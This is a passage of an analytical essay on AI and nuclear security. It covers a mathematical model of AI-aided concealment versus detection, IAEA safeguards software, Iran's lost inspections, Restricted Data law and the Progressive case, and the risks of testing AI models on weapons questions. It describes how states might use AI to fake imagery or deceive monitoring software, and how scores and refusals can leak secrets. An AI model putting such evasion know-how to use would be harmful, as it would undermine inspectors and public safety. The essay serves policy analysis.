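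A rival that loses its lead can still be dangerous, and in this example both countries can field new weapons sooner. Williams thinks that the ability to field them quickly would discourage Russia and China from seeking an advantage with novel weapons, since the United States could soon answer them. But Russia and China might instead conclude that they need to move faster themselves. Generous and his colleagues concede that their proposal to prepare a wide range of new weapons could set off a destabilising arms race. Hruby warned in 2023 that building more weapons "could be the wrong answer".

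## Could AI hide a nuclear programme, or expose one?

AI could help a state hide a nuclear programme and help others find it, and it is unclear from the public evidence which effect will be larger. Allison and Herzog have modelled this contest mathematically, but most of the numbers in their model are their own estimates. The clearest measured gain in detection comes from cameras inside facilities that governments have already declared, but a secret programme would probably be elsewhere.

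### A model of hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog sort the technologies into two groups. Proliferation-enabling technologies, such as AI, 3D printing and simulation software, make a secret weapons programme easier to run. They can reduce the number of specialists and the size of the buildings it needs. Detection-enhancing technologies, such as satellites, radiation sensors and software for analysing trade records, make the programme easier to find.

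Companies improve AI continuously because customers pay for it, while governments and international agencies tend to improve detection in jumps, often after a failure. For example, inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme until 1991. Its discovery led to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access in states that accept it.

In the model, each group has a score that changes over time: *P*(*t*) for the ability to evade detection and *D*(*t*) for the ability to detect. The scores have no units, and only the gap between them matters. Allison and Herzog call this gap the Relative Advantage Index:

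RAI = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*)

They start the clock in 2025 with *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, so the index starts at −30 and detection is well ahead. *P* then follows an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply at first and flattens as it approaches a ceiling:

*P*(*t*) = *P*<sub>max</sub> / (1 + (*P*<sub>max</sub>/*P*<sub>0</sub> − 1) × *e*<sup>−*gt*</sup>)

The ceiling reflects the fact that someone still has to obtain and process nuclear material, however good the AI is. *D* rises in steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. The gap between the scores determines the chance that monitors detect an attempt to build a weapon:

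chance of detection = π<sub>0</sub> + (1 − π<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + *e*<sup>κ × RAI + θ</sup>)

This chance never falls below a floor, π<sub>0</sub>, because a real programme involves physical work that somebody might notice.

The gap can also affect how many states try. A government that fears discovery may keep to a civilian programme that would let it build a weapon later, while one that expects to escape notice may begin secret weapons work. The yearly rate of attempts, or hazard, therefore rises when detection falls far behind:

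λ(*t*) = λ<sub>0</sub> × [1 + η / (1 + *e*<sup>−β(RAI − τ)</sup>)]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P*<sub>0</sub>, *D*<sub>0</sub> | Starting scores | 20 and 50 | Judgement that detection is now ahead |
| *g* | Yearly growth rate of *P* | 0.23, 0.33 or 1.19 | Doubling times of other technologies |
| *P*<sub>max</sub> | Ceiling on *P* | 120 | Judgement |
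| κ | How sharply detection responds to the gap | 0.4 or 0.6 | An IAEA target of about 90 percent detection; the higher value is a judgement |
| θ | Shifts the gap at which the odds are roughly even | 0 | Judgement |
| π<sub>0</sub> | Lowest possible chance of detection | 0.10 | Judgement |
| λ<sub>0</sub> | Attempts per year when detection is ahead | 0.05 | Judgement, compared with a few past cases |
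| η | Largest proportional rise in attempts | 3 | Judgement |
| β | How quickly attempts rise around τ | 0.10 | Judgement |
| τ | Gap at which attempts are halfway to their maximum | 40 | Judgement |

### From a yearly rate to a ten-year probability

A rate of 0.05 attempts a year means one attempt every 20 years on average, or half an attempt per decade. To get the expected number of *undetected* attempts, *R*, the model multiplies the rate at each moment by the chance of escaping detection and adds up the results over *T* years:

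*R*(*T*) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> λ(*t*) × (1 − chance of detection at *t*) d*t*

If the chance of escape were 90 percent throughout, *R* over ten years would be 0.05 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.45. That does not mean a 45 percent chance of an undetected attempt, because some decades would have two or more and others none. If attempts are random and independent, the conversion is:

chance of at least one = 1 − *e*<sup>−*R*</sup>

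An *R* of 0.45 therefore gives 36 percent.

### The six scenarios

The scenarios combine three rates of technological growth with two detection policies. In Limited AI, models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, and enabling technology doubles every three years at first. In Disruptive AI, the doubling time is about 25 months, the interval between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o3. In Transformative AI, the doubling time is seven months, and AI helps to build better AI.

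The ordinary detection policy has the two small upgrades already described. The alternative, a "moonshot", has upgrades of 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6, and raises κ to 0.6 to represent better combination of sensor data. The overtaking dates in this table follow from the equations, and the other results are Allison and Herzog's own:

| Scenario | Year when *P* overtakes *D* | *R* over ten years | Chance of at least one undetected attempt | Same chance if weak detection encourages attempts |
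|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 6.3 | 0.17 | 16% | 16% |
| Limited AI, moonshot | 10.3 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 4.4 | 0.26 | 23% | 30% |
| Disruptive AI, moonshot | 7.2 | 0.13 | 12% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 1.1 | 0.40 | 33% | 76% |
| Transformative AI, moonshot | 1.4 | 0.39 | 32% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that heavy early spending on detection can contain the risk if AI advances moderately. If it advances very fast, they would rely more on controlling the enabling technology, for example through export controls and limits on distributing models, and on reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

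Transformative AI is the easiest scenario to check by hand. With a ceiling of 120 and a starting score of 20, *P* reaches the detectors' score of 50 when:

120 / (1 + 5*e*<sup>−1.19*t*</sup>) = 50, so *t* ≈ 1.07 years

Detection is almost certain until shortly before that date and drops to its 10 percent floor soon after it. States therefore have about 8.93 years of the decade in which to escape notice:

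*R* ≈ 0.05 × 0.9 × 8.93 ≈ 0.40

chance of at least one = 1 − *e*<sup>−0.40</sup> ≈ 33 percent

Both figures match the published ones. The full calculation for Limited AI gives 0.16 instead of 0.17, and the other results without the rising hazard are similarly close. (One version of the detection equation in the article has a reversed sign, which would make detection improve as proliferators pull ahead. The version above reproduces the results.) With the rising hazard, the printed values give an *R* of about 1.34 for Transformative AI, somewhat below the published 1.44.

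### What the results depend on

As the hand calculation suggests, the model's result depends almost entirely on when *P* overtakes *D*. The moonshot does so little in Transformative AI because it postpones that date by only four months. An even faster AI would hardly change the result either, because *P* already overtakes *D* in the second year and *R* cannot exceed 0.45 unless the rate of attempts rises.

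The moonshot's great success in Limited AI depends heavily on the ten-year limit. *P* overtakes *D* about four months after the calculation stops. If the calculation ran for 15 years with no further upgrades, *R* would be about 0.21 with the moonshot and 0.39 without it, a reduction of a little under half, compared with 98 percent over ten years.

Detection must eventually lose in every scenario because the ceiling on *P* is 120 and the detectors' score never rises above 82. Allison and Herzog tried only ceilings from 100 to 140. Material constraints might hold *P* to 70, in which case the moonshot would keep detection ahead indefinitely. The article gives no measurement that would rule out a ceiling that low.

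Very few of the model's values come from data about nuclear programmes. The growth rates describe 3D printing, computer chips and AI, and applying them to the ability to deceive inspectors is a guess. The 90 percent used to set κ is an IAEA goal for detecting the diversion of significant amounts of material, not a record of how often monitors have found secret sites. In the model, monitors have a 90 percent chance of detecting a secret programme when they are only about 5 points ahead. At the starting gap of 30 points, the programme has roughly a 1 in 180,000 chance of escaping detection, which seems far too low given that Iraq's programme went undetected for years.

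The rate of attempts has the best empirical support of the assumptions, but that support is limited. Allison and Herzog assume that ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5 percent chance of starting a secret programme in any year, which gives 0.05 attempts a year. They compare this with four clandestine efforts uncovered between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Without the two that began before 1991, the rate is about 0.06 a year. But two cases in 34 years are compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with any true rate from about 0.007 to 0.21. *R* is proportional to this rate, so the 33 percent chance in Transformative AI could be anywhere from 6 to 82 percent, even if the other assumptions are correct. The comparison also leaves out any undetected programmes.

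Some of the article's statements about sensitivity do not fit its equations. It states that raising the detection floor from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but the chance of escape would fall only from 90 to 85 percent, reducing the risk by about 6 percent. The conclusion also relies on "elasticities", which should show how much the risk changes when the gap changes by one point. The published figures are instead the proportional differences between each scenario's risk and that of Disruptive AI (0.403 / 0.261 − 1 = 0.54, for example). In Disruptive AI, an extra point for the detectors would delay overtaking by about five weeks and reduce the risk by about 2 percent.

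The rising hazard has a much larger effect. Increasing η from 1 to 5 more than doubles *R* in Transformative AI. No historical case shows what η should be. Allison and Herzog chose 3 to represent two or three extra states starting programmes when they see detection fail.

### Why independence matters

Allison and Herzog treat decisions to build a weapon as independent events, which they acknowledge is a deliberate simplification. One country's bomb can lead a rival to want its own. Suppose attempts always came in pairs, while the expected number stayed at the 1.44 published for Transformative AI with a rising hazard. The chance of at least one undetected attempt would fall from 76 to 51 percent, because the attempts would be concentrated in fewer of the possible decades. But the chance of four or more would rise from 6 to 16 percent. Assuming independence would therefore understate the risk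 for a policymaker worried about a chain reaction of new nuclear states.

Dependence between programmes can also reduce the danger, because discovering one can lead to tougher inspections for everyone, as happened after Iraq's was discovered. The model leaves out this effect because its inspection upgrades arrive on fixed dates whatever happens.

In the model, monitors also get only one chance to catch each attempt, though a programme lasts for years. If they had an independent 10 percent chance every year, they would catch a five-year programme 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>).

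Allison and Herzog (2025) describe their model in *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility* as "a conceptual framework, not a forecast" on the web page for its interactive version. It works well as a framework because it shows that an early improvement in detection can be worth more than a bigger one that comes too late, and because critics can see exactly which assumption to dispute. I would not quote any of its percentages as an estimate of risk.

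### AI in IAEA safeguards

The IAEA has far more information to examine than its staff can comfortably handle. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

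AI's clearest published benefit is in reviewing camera footage. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has developed software that picks out the periods when something relevant may have happened at a nuclear facility. In one example, it cut the events needing close human review from 700 in six months to 11, according to the centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). Inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, are now introducing the software across the EU.

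*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes how inspectors can train software to find activities of interest in surveillance images. A general vision model, already trained on a large collection of pictures, turns each image into a numerical description. A small classifier then uses that description to decide whether the image shows the activity. Inspectors train a separate classifier for each camera and each area it covers, because equipment and routines differ so much between facilities. To save labour, the software selects the most useful images for inspectors to label and applies those labels to similar images.

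The 98 percent figure measures how much work the tool saves, not how accurately it detects events. The Joint Research Centre also claims that the tool spots every relevant event. If it missed none in the six-month example, there were at most 11, and a perfect score on 11 events is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 24 percent. The validation campaign that Casado-Coscolla and colleagues ran at the inspectorates was presumably larger. Even so, an inspectorate should want the miss rate for each type of event, particularly rare ones that someone has tried to disguise.

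Newer tools need less training. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes software from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that lets a reviewer search surveillance images by typing a description. The researchers tried it during a training exercise, processing the images overnight and showing the results on the last day. The audience liked it, which suggests inspectors would use such a tool but is little evidence of how much it would miss.

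*AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) reports that the agency also uses AI to sort through scientific publications and other open sources for signs that a state's declaration is incomplete. This use is more relevant to finding secret sites. But a state that leaves a facility out of its declaration is also likely to keep it out of journals, so the software has to find indirect clues.

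The IAEA is cautious about going further with AI. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, its report on a January 2025 workshop with 30 outside experts, warns that language models will inevitably invent plausible but false answers. It adds that AI cannot replace inspectors or recommend the agency's conclusions about a state. An accusation of secret weapons work can lead to sanctions or war, so a government would reasonably expect a person to be able to explain the evidence.

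### Satellites, trade records and sensors

The commercial operator Maxar collects about 80 terabytes of satellite imagery a day, according to *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (2024). No team of analysts could look at all of it, but software can search large areas for changes and pass the interesting ones to a person.

Training that software is difficult because there are so few nuclear sites to learn from. For *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models* (2024), researchers gathered 202 usable images of 185 nuclear power plants from around the world. Secret enrichment plants are much rarer, and their builders try to disguise them. Both projects therefore generate artificial images. The first also uses them to invent whole sites for exercises in which players must work out whether a country is complying with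 an agreement.

Satellites that measure heat may show that a building is in use when an ordinary photograph does not. Allison and Herzog say that combining thermal images with AI has shown early promise, but that fully automatic detection remains hard because states hide the signs.

National intelligence agencies also use pattern-recognition software to look for illicit purchases in trade, financial and shipping records. Legitimate industry buys much of the same equipment, so false alarms are as big a problem here as for Anthropic's classifier. Combining sources helps, because an odd purchase is more suspicious if the buyer's address is next to a building that has just appeared in satellite images.

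The organisation preparing to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty uses machine learning to tell nuclear explosions from earthquakes. It combines seismic readings with underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air, and traces of radioactive material, and aims to detect one-kiloton explosions at least 90 percent of the time. Much smaller tests may require measurements at the site, and *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) explores how software could interpret gamma rays from the material left behind. The NNSA's safeguards office funded a related project at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, *Data-driven optimization of pixelated CdZnTe spectrometers for uranium enrichment assay* (2025), which aims to improve detectors that measure how enriched a uranium sample is.

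These last two methods work only if someone can bring a detector close to the material. Better software does not give inspectors access to a facility, though it makes them more effective once they are inside.

### Iran: hiding without AI

On 2 February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). In September the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors had done no verification on the ground in Iran for more than six months, apart from one inspection of the Bushehr power plant in June (*UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*). For over a year the agency had been unable to keep track of Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60 percent.

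Satellites have filled only part of the gap. Commercial images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan linked to that uranium. There are also signs of movement around Pickaxe Mountain, another tunnel complex, which the agency has never inspected. Jornal do Comércio's *AIEA perde visibilidade sobre programa nuclear do Irã e não vê inspeções* (2026) reported that Grossi said the agency had no firm information about what was happening there. AI could count the vehicles faster than an analyst, but it could not identify their cargo from overhead images.

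In Allison and Herzog's model, the detectors' score can only stay level or rise. For Iran it has fallen, for political and military reasons rather than technological ones. A model that included inspectors' access would probably show that getting them back into Iran would improve detection more than several upgrades to their software.

### How a state could use AI against detection

AI could help a state hide a nuclear programme by leaving less to detect. If AI reduces the need for specialists and foreign purchases, fewer people could reveal the programme and fewer suspicious orders would appear in trade records. Simulation can replace some experiments that outsiders might notice. AI might also help produce nuclear material, a possibility raised at the IAEA workshop. It is unclear how much smaller a programme would become, since it would still need a plant to produce the material.

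A government could also use AI to falsify the evidence. Generative AI can produce convincing documents, photographs and video, and Parada and colleagues list manipulated satellite imagery among the risks to safeguards. The technique used to make training pictures for detection software can also make fakes. Posting a false picture on social media is much easier than planting one in a satellite company's files, and a fake would also have to be consistent with images taken by other companies on other days. But a government could still use fakes that fail this comparison to waste analysts' time or to persuade other governments that the real evidence is doubtful.

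A state could also interfere with the monitoring system itself. Experts at the IAEA workshop warned that AI agents could make it easier to deceive staff on a large scale, and called for strong protection against unauthorised access and manipulated data. As inspectors rely more on software to choose what they look at, a state gains more by deceiving that software. Reviewing a random sample of the footage filtered out by the software would be a sensible precaution, and the 98 percent saving would leave plenty of time for it.

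The IAEA can use AI to counter all of this, but it has to validate each tool and protect the confidential information of the states it inspects. A state hiding a programme can use software without first proving to a board of governors that it is reliable. This supports Allison and Herzog's view that detection will tend to lag, although their numbers do not measure the size of the lag.

### Finding other states' arsenals

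AI might also locate weapons that already exist. States with nuclear weapons deter attack partly by ensuring that some of their forces would survive one, so they move missiles around on trucks or hide them in submarines. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed the threat to these forces in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

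The case for worry is strongest for mobile missiles. American satellites, aircraft and intercepts probably already provide more data than analysts can process, and pictures from military parades could help train software to recognise the launchers. AI could greatly shrink the area an attacker had to bomb, even if it couldn't locate each launcher exactly.

Submarines are much harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are vast and increasingly noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI might combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but covering even part of the ocean would take enormous numbers of underwater vehicles or sensors.

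The main reply is that states hiding their weapons will adapt, often cheaply. They can cover roads with netting, build decoys, drive launchers faster or play recorded submarine noise underwater. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick's view that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years. He also accepts that adaptation can be slow. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to destroy them all at once.

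An attacker would need to find nearly everything, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose AI gave an attacker a 95 percent chance of finding each of ten submarines, independently. The chance of finding all ten would be:

0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 60 percent

Few leaders would accept a 40 percent risk of nuclear retaliation, and they could not rehearse the attack to improve the estimate. The odds are better for monitors looking for a secret weapons programme, because they need to notice only one trace of it. If the programme leaves ten independent traces and monitors have a 10 percent chance of noticing each, they have about a 65 percent chance of noticing at least one (these numbers are also invented). Improvements in AI could therefore expose a hidden enrichment plant long before they made a first strike attractive.

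## What secrets do the assessments put at risk?

Evaluators who test whether an AI model could help build a nuclear weapon have to write down difficult weapons problems, the right answers and the model's mistakes, all of which could help a foreign weapons designer. US law also lets the government treat a text as secret even if a private person, or perhaps a chatbot, wrote it from public sources. The resulting precautions are mostly sensible, but they mean that almost nobody outside government can check the assessments. The weapons laboratories have also started running commercial AI models on their own secrets, which creates a new target for theft.

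### Secret from the start

Most American secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it is created until the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons; the production of "special nuclear material", which broadly means plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. Congress did not limit the definition to government documents, so a physicist working alone at home could in principle create Restricted Data.

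Taken literally, the definition would cover much of a university course in reactor engineering. The Department of Energy narrows it in *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations (RD is Restricted Data, and the other two are related categories). The department presumes that basic science, most civilian reactor technology and general descriptions of material production are unclassified, and that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps of material production are Restricted Data. Before classifying anything new, officials must consider whether it would significantly help an adversary, and whether it is already so well known that classifying it would damage the system's credibility. If they have significant doubt, they must leave it unclassified.

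A stricter procedure applies to information that a private person produced without a government contract. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify it, and the decision must be in writing. The department must then announce the decision publicly, but it can leave out the details.

The government seems to have used this power rarely. Secrecy News, a Federation of American Scientists publication, once reported that the only case was SILEX, a privately developed method of enriching uranium. It then printed a correction, because the director of the department's classification office and a former director each remembered another case. One was a different enrichment technology, and the other was a company's work on laser fusion in the early 1970s.

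### The *Progressive* case

The courts have tested the government's power to suppress a privately written nuclear text only once, and did not settle it. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing American monthly, commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to write about secrecy in the weapons industry. Morland had no security clearance and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months he visited weapons facilities, interviewed employees with the Department of Energy's permission, and pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works.

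The magazine sent his article to the department in February 1979 and asked it to check the article's technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite the article. The magazine refused, and the government sued. Its lawyers conceded that some of the information was public, but argued that the government could still restrict public facts if they threatened immediate and irreparable harm once "drawn together, synthesized and collated". *The Progressive* argued that any diligent reader could find the material, and that the constitutional right to a free press barred the government from stopping publication in advance.

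In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), Judge Robert Warren sided with the government. He found that the article contained vital concepts that he could not find in public sources, and that no earlier publication had given such a complete and accurate account. He worried that it could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get a bomb sooner, which AI testers would call uplift to a state. He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people.

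Warren had no measurement of how much time the article would save, only written statements from experts who disagreed. He decided by comparing the two possible mistakes. If he wrongly stopped the article, the ban could be lifted later, but nobody could undo a nuclear war that publication had helped cause. This reasoning is persuasive but hard to limit, because it would justify suppressing almost any technical fact about hydrogen bombs, however little time it saved.

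In September 1979, a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter in which Chuck Hansen, an amateur researcher, set out what he had deduced about the bomb from public sources. This led the government to drop its case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), and the magazine printed Morland's article in November. No higher court ever ruled on whether the injunction was constitutional, and Warren's opinion does not bind other judges.

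### Can a chatbot produce Restricted Data?

In *AI “Born Secret”?*, the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue that a model which gives instructions for a bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them from public sources. If a company runs the model on its own computers and can filter the answers, perhaps only the answers are secret. An open-weight model is a harder case, because anyone who downloads its weights, the numbers it learned in training, can try to extract what they contain. The weights themselves might therefore be "born secret".

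The Act punishes people who communicate Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it or to help a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson observe that once Warren had found the article harmful, he largely assumed that the magazine had "reason to believe". They suggest that a court could make the same assumption about an AI company, especially one that had publicly warned about nuclear risks from future models. That would perversely penalise the companies that are most open about the danger.

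They see a "high chance" that the law would hold a model liable for such output, which seems too confident given the department's procedure for private information. Secrecy News notes that Morland's dispute concerned information the government had already produced and classified. A model that rediscovered such information would presumably be in Morland's position. If a model produced something new, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary would apparently have to classify it in writing. If companies referred just 20 doubtful answers a day, the two officials would face 7,300 decisions a year, so they would probably have to classify whole subjects instead of single answers. It would also be hard for a company to tell rediscovery from invention, because it can't see what the government already knows.

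NSM-25 and the ATOMIC Act both treat the disclosure of Restricted Data by AI models as a real problem, but neither settles when a model's answer counts as such a disclosure. As of August 2026, the department's rules on what counts as Restricted Data did not mention AI.

Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and guidance, particularly for smaller developers, who lack the big laboratories' private contacts with officials. There is a loose precedent from 1972, when the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the weapons programme, instructed anyone working on isotope separation to notify it once they had demonstrated a process, so that it could advise them on classification. The government could use a similar notice to tell AI developers when to contact the department, without revealing what its experts would look for. Zhang and Henderson also wonder whether restricting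 information is the right approach. If ordinary people have models that can reconstruct secrets, governments may do better to focus on later steps towards a weapon.

### Harmless facts that become sensitive together

The compilation problem is that facts that are harmless on their own can become sensitive once someone gathers them, as the government argued about Morland's article. Warren credited Morland with recognising which facts were relevant, asking the right questions and making good guesses. Warren also mentioned the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Few people have Taylor's ability, but a language model can do much of the reading and comparing for those who don't.

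Officials who review documents one at a time can't easily prevent this. A hundred harmless documents make 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, far too many to check. In 1979 the government could at least read the manuscript before publication, but a model produces its compilation only when a user asks, and may produce a different one the next day.

But a compilation is much less useful if the reader cannot tell whether it is right. Suppose a model combines ten claims from public sources and each has an independent 90 percent chance of being correct. The chance that all ten are correct is:

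0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 35 percent

A proliferator would therefore gain a lot if someone who knew the real answers confirmed which claims were correct. Experts do this when they grade a model's answers.

### How a test can give secrets away

The department forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of anything in the open literature that they suspect is secret. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, such comments can do more damage than the original publication. Leaked information does not automatically become unclassified, so experts have to keep quiet even about things that anybody can look up. The rule covers published material, but the same reasoning applies to a chatbot's answers.

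A test question can reveal sensitive information even without its answer. Someone who reads a question about why a process fails under certain conditions learns that it does fail. In 1978 Morland persuaded a member of Congress to send the department some questions about plutonium production, and the department classified the questions. The compilation problem also applies, because two hundred questions might each be harmless but together could show which problems weapons designers think matter most.

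Expert corrections reveal more, because they lead from a wrong answer towards the right one. The government faced this problem when it sued *The Progressive*. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator that officials' sworn statements had tacitly confirmed that Morland's account was substantially correct. The department classified the scientists' letter. Morland later published corrections to his article, based partly on what he had learned during the case.

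Even a bare score contains information. Someone with eight possible answers to a problem needs only three yes-or-no replies to find the right one, because 2<sup>3</sup> = 8. A total can be enough if the person can retake the test. If changing one answer raises the total from 30 to 31, the new answer is correct. A company could learn secrets this way without trying, so it makes sense for the NNSA to give Anthropic only high-level metrics. Publishing a high score would also show proliferators which model to use.

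Even without answers, a list of forbidden topics shows what the government considers important, and perhaps which of many public claims are true. The Code of Federal Regulations therefore requires agencies to restrict access even to unclassified documents if they contain topics from the department's classification guides. Hansen wanted to use this kind of hint to judge a competition he ran to design a hydrogen bomb. The winner would be the first person whose design the department classified.

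AI companies face a similar difficulty with refusals. A chatbot that answers some nuclear questions but visibly refuses others shows users roughly what is off limits. A classifier that labels conversations for later review reveals less, but the user still gets the answer.

### What outsiders lose

The government and the companies have found several ways to test models without spreading these secrets, but each makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

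The most secure method is to bring the model into a classified computer system, as the NNSA did with Claude, so that the questions, answers and grades never have to leave. But independent researchers cannot repeat the test or check it for mistakes. The classified copy of the model can also become older than the public version, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government tested the version people are using.

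Companies can also employ people with security clearances. When OpenAI announced a partnership with the national laboratories in January 2025, it said that cleared staff would review uses of its models and advise on safety (Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*). The NNSA can tell these employees about problems it could not otherwise explain to the company, but they cannot pass the explanation on to uncleared colleagues. If their employer made a misleading public claim about nuclear risk, they might not be able to correct it without breaking the law. *The Progressive*'s lawyers got clearances in 1979 and then could not tell their clients what they had heard. Morland and his editors declined clearances because the conditions would have restricted what they could publish. An independent critic of AI testing would also have to choose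 between getting a clearance and avoiding those restrictions.

Synthetic test data, such as the prompts for Anthropic's classifier, would be the easiest to publish, but prompts based on the NNSA's examples may still hint at what worries the agency. If only the percentages are published, outsiders can check the arithmetic but not whether the prompts were realistic.

A list of warning signs at a lower classification level, like the one the NNSA gave Anthropic, lets a company use the agency's knowledge without seeing the underlying secrets. But staff who do not know why a sign is on the list will find it hard to tell when it is outdated. The public cannot read the list, so researchers whose harmless work resembles one of the signs have no way to object.

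In 1979, at the urging of the Federation of American Scientists, Warren proposed that a panel mediate over the disputed passages in the magazine's article and report within ten days. Its members would be two senior weapons scientists, two media representatives, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair, all with clearances. The parties did not agree to it, but a similar panel might work better for AI testing. It could read the NNSA's tests and publish a short opinion on whether they were thorough, without describing them. The public would have to trust the panel, but that is easier than trusting only the agency that ran the tests and the company that wants to sell the model.

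### AI systems that work with the secrets

Assessors handle secrets to find out whether AI is dangerous, but the weapons laboratories also want to use AI on those secrets in their daily work. On 30 June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing system, built with Amazon Web Services, to connect its scattered laboratories and factories. It is the first cloud authorised to process Secret Restricted Data across the whole weapons complex. Secret is the middle of three classification levels, so the authorisation does not appear to cover Top Secret records. The agency plans to use the system for engineering, simulation and data analysis, and for its first projects under the Genesis Mission.

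The same system might be a convenient place to test new models for misuse, but the NNSA did not list that among its uses.

The companies already work closely with the national laboratories. OpenAI's partnership was to give about 15,000 laboratory scientists access to its models and install one on Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer. Amazon says it is providing the laboratories with frontier AI models and its own chips. FedScoop reported that Amazon's $10 million pilot for the NNSA runs in a classified cloud and is part of a $30 million contract that should last until 2027.

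These projects can use secret data in two ways. A laboratory can let a commercial model read secret files while answering a question, which does not change the model. Or it can train the model further on those files, which puts some of their contents into the weights. In December 2025 the NNSA asked companies for ideas on preparing data for AI training and on "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering", so it evidently intends to do some training. The agency's announcements do not make clear whether any large model has yet been trained on weapon designs.

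### If someone steals the model

A model trained on weapons records would be an unusually attractive target for theft. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A stolen model might answer questions about the records, whereas a thief with a truckload of documents would need experts to find the useful ones. The model could also be the worst form of the compilation problem, since it might combine records that the laboratories had deliberately kept apart. Classification reviewers could not solve this by removing a few pages, because the weights do not store the records as separate pages.

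The secrets could leak without a theft too. Employees with clearances are normally allowed to see only what they need for their work, but a model trained on everything might reveal warhead physics to a machinist. The laboratories could reduce both dangers by keeping the records in a separate database and letting the model look up only what each user is allowed to read. Somebody who stole only the model would then get little more than the commercial version. The model would probably be less skilled, though, which is one reason the laboratories might want to train it on the records anyway.

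*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is mainly about the unclassified systems where companies and laboratories prepare data, train models and work together. These are more exposed than classified weapons systems, which run on isolated networks but can still be attacked. A hacker who wanted only a company's AI technology might also pick up information about nuclear work. American officials might mistake the break-in for an attempt to spy on nuclear systems and retaliate more strongly than they would against ordinary commercial theft.

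CSIS also expects attackers to avoid well-defended laboratories and look for weaker partners. The Chinese-linked group Silk Typhoon, for example, has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to take sensitive data. Suppose 20 organisations hold copies of the same data and each has an independent 1 percent chance of a serious breach in a year (these numbers are invented):

chance of at least one breach = 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup> ≈ 18 percent

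This concern is strongest for the American Science Cloud, a planned system for sharing scientific data among government, companies and universities. CSIS recommends strictly checking the identities of the system's users and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. It also wants Congress to renew a law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, and the government to treat leading AI companies as critical infrastructure.

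Despite these risks, CSIS does not oppose the partnerships. AI could help the laboratories find faults in the stockpile earlier, detect intruders in their networks and track other countries' nuclear activities.

Brandon Williams, the NNSA's administrator, bases the government's case on speed. In FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, he said that his agency was the world's leading customer for high-performance computing for 30 years, but that industry now spends far more on AI than the government can. In his view, industry is moving fastest, and an agency that builds its own isolated system falls behind, so the technology is out of date by the time it finishes. Williams said that the government can no longer take five to seven years over a purchase, and that he was also making sure the agency protected its assets.

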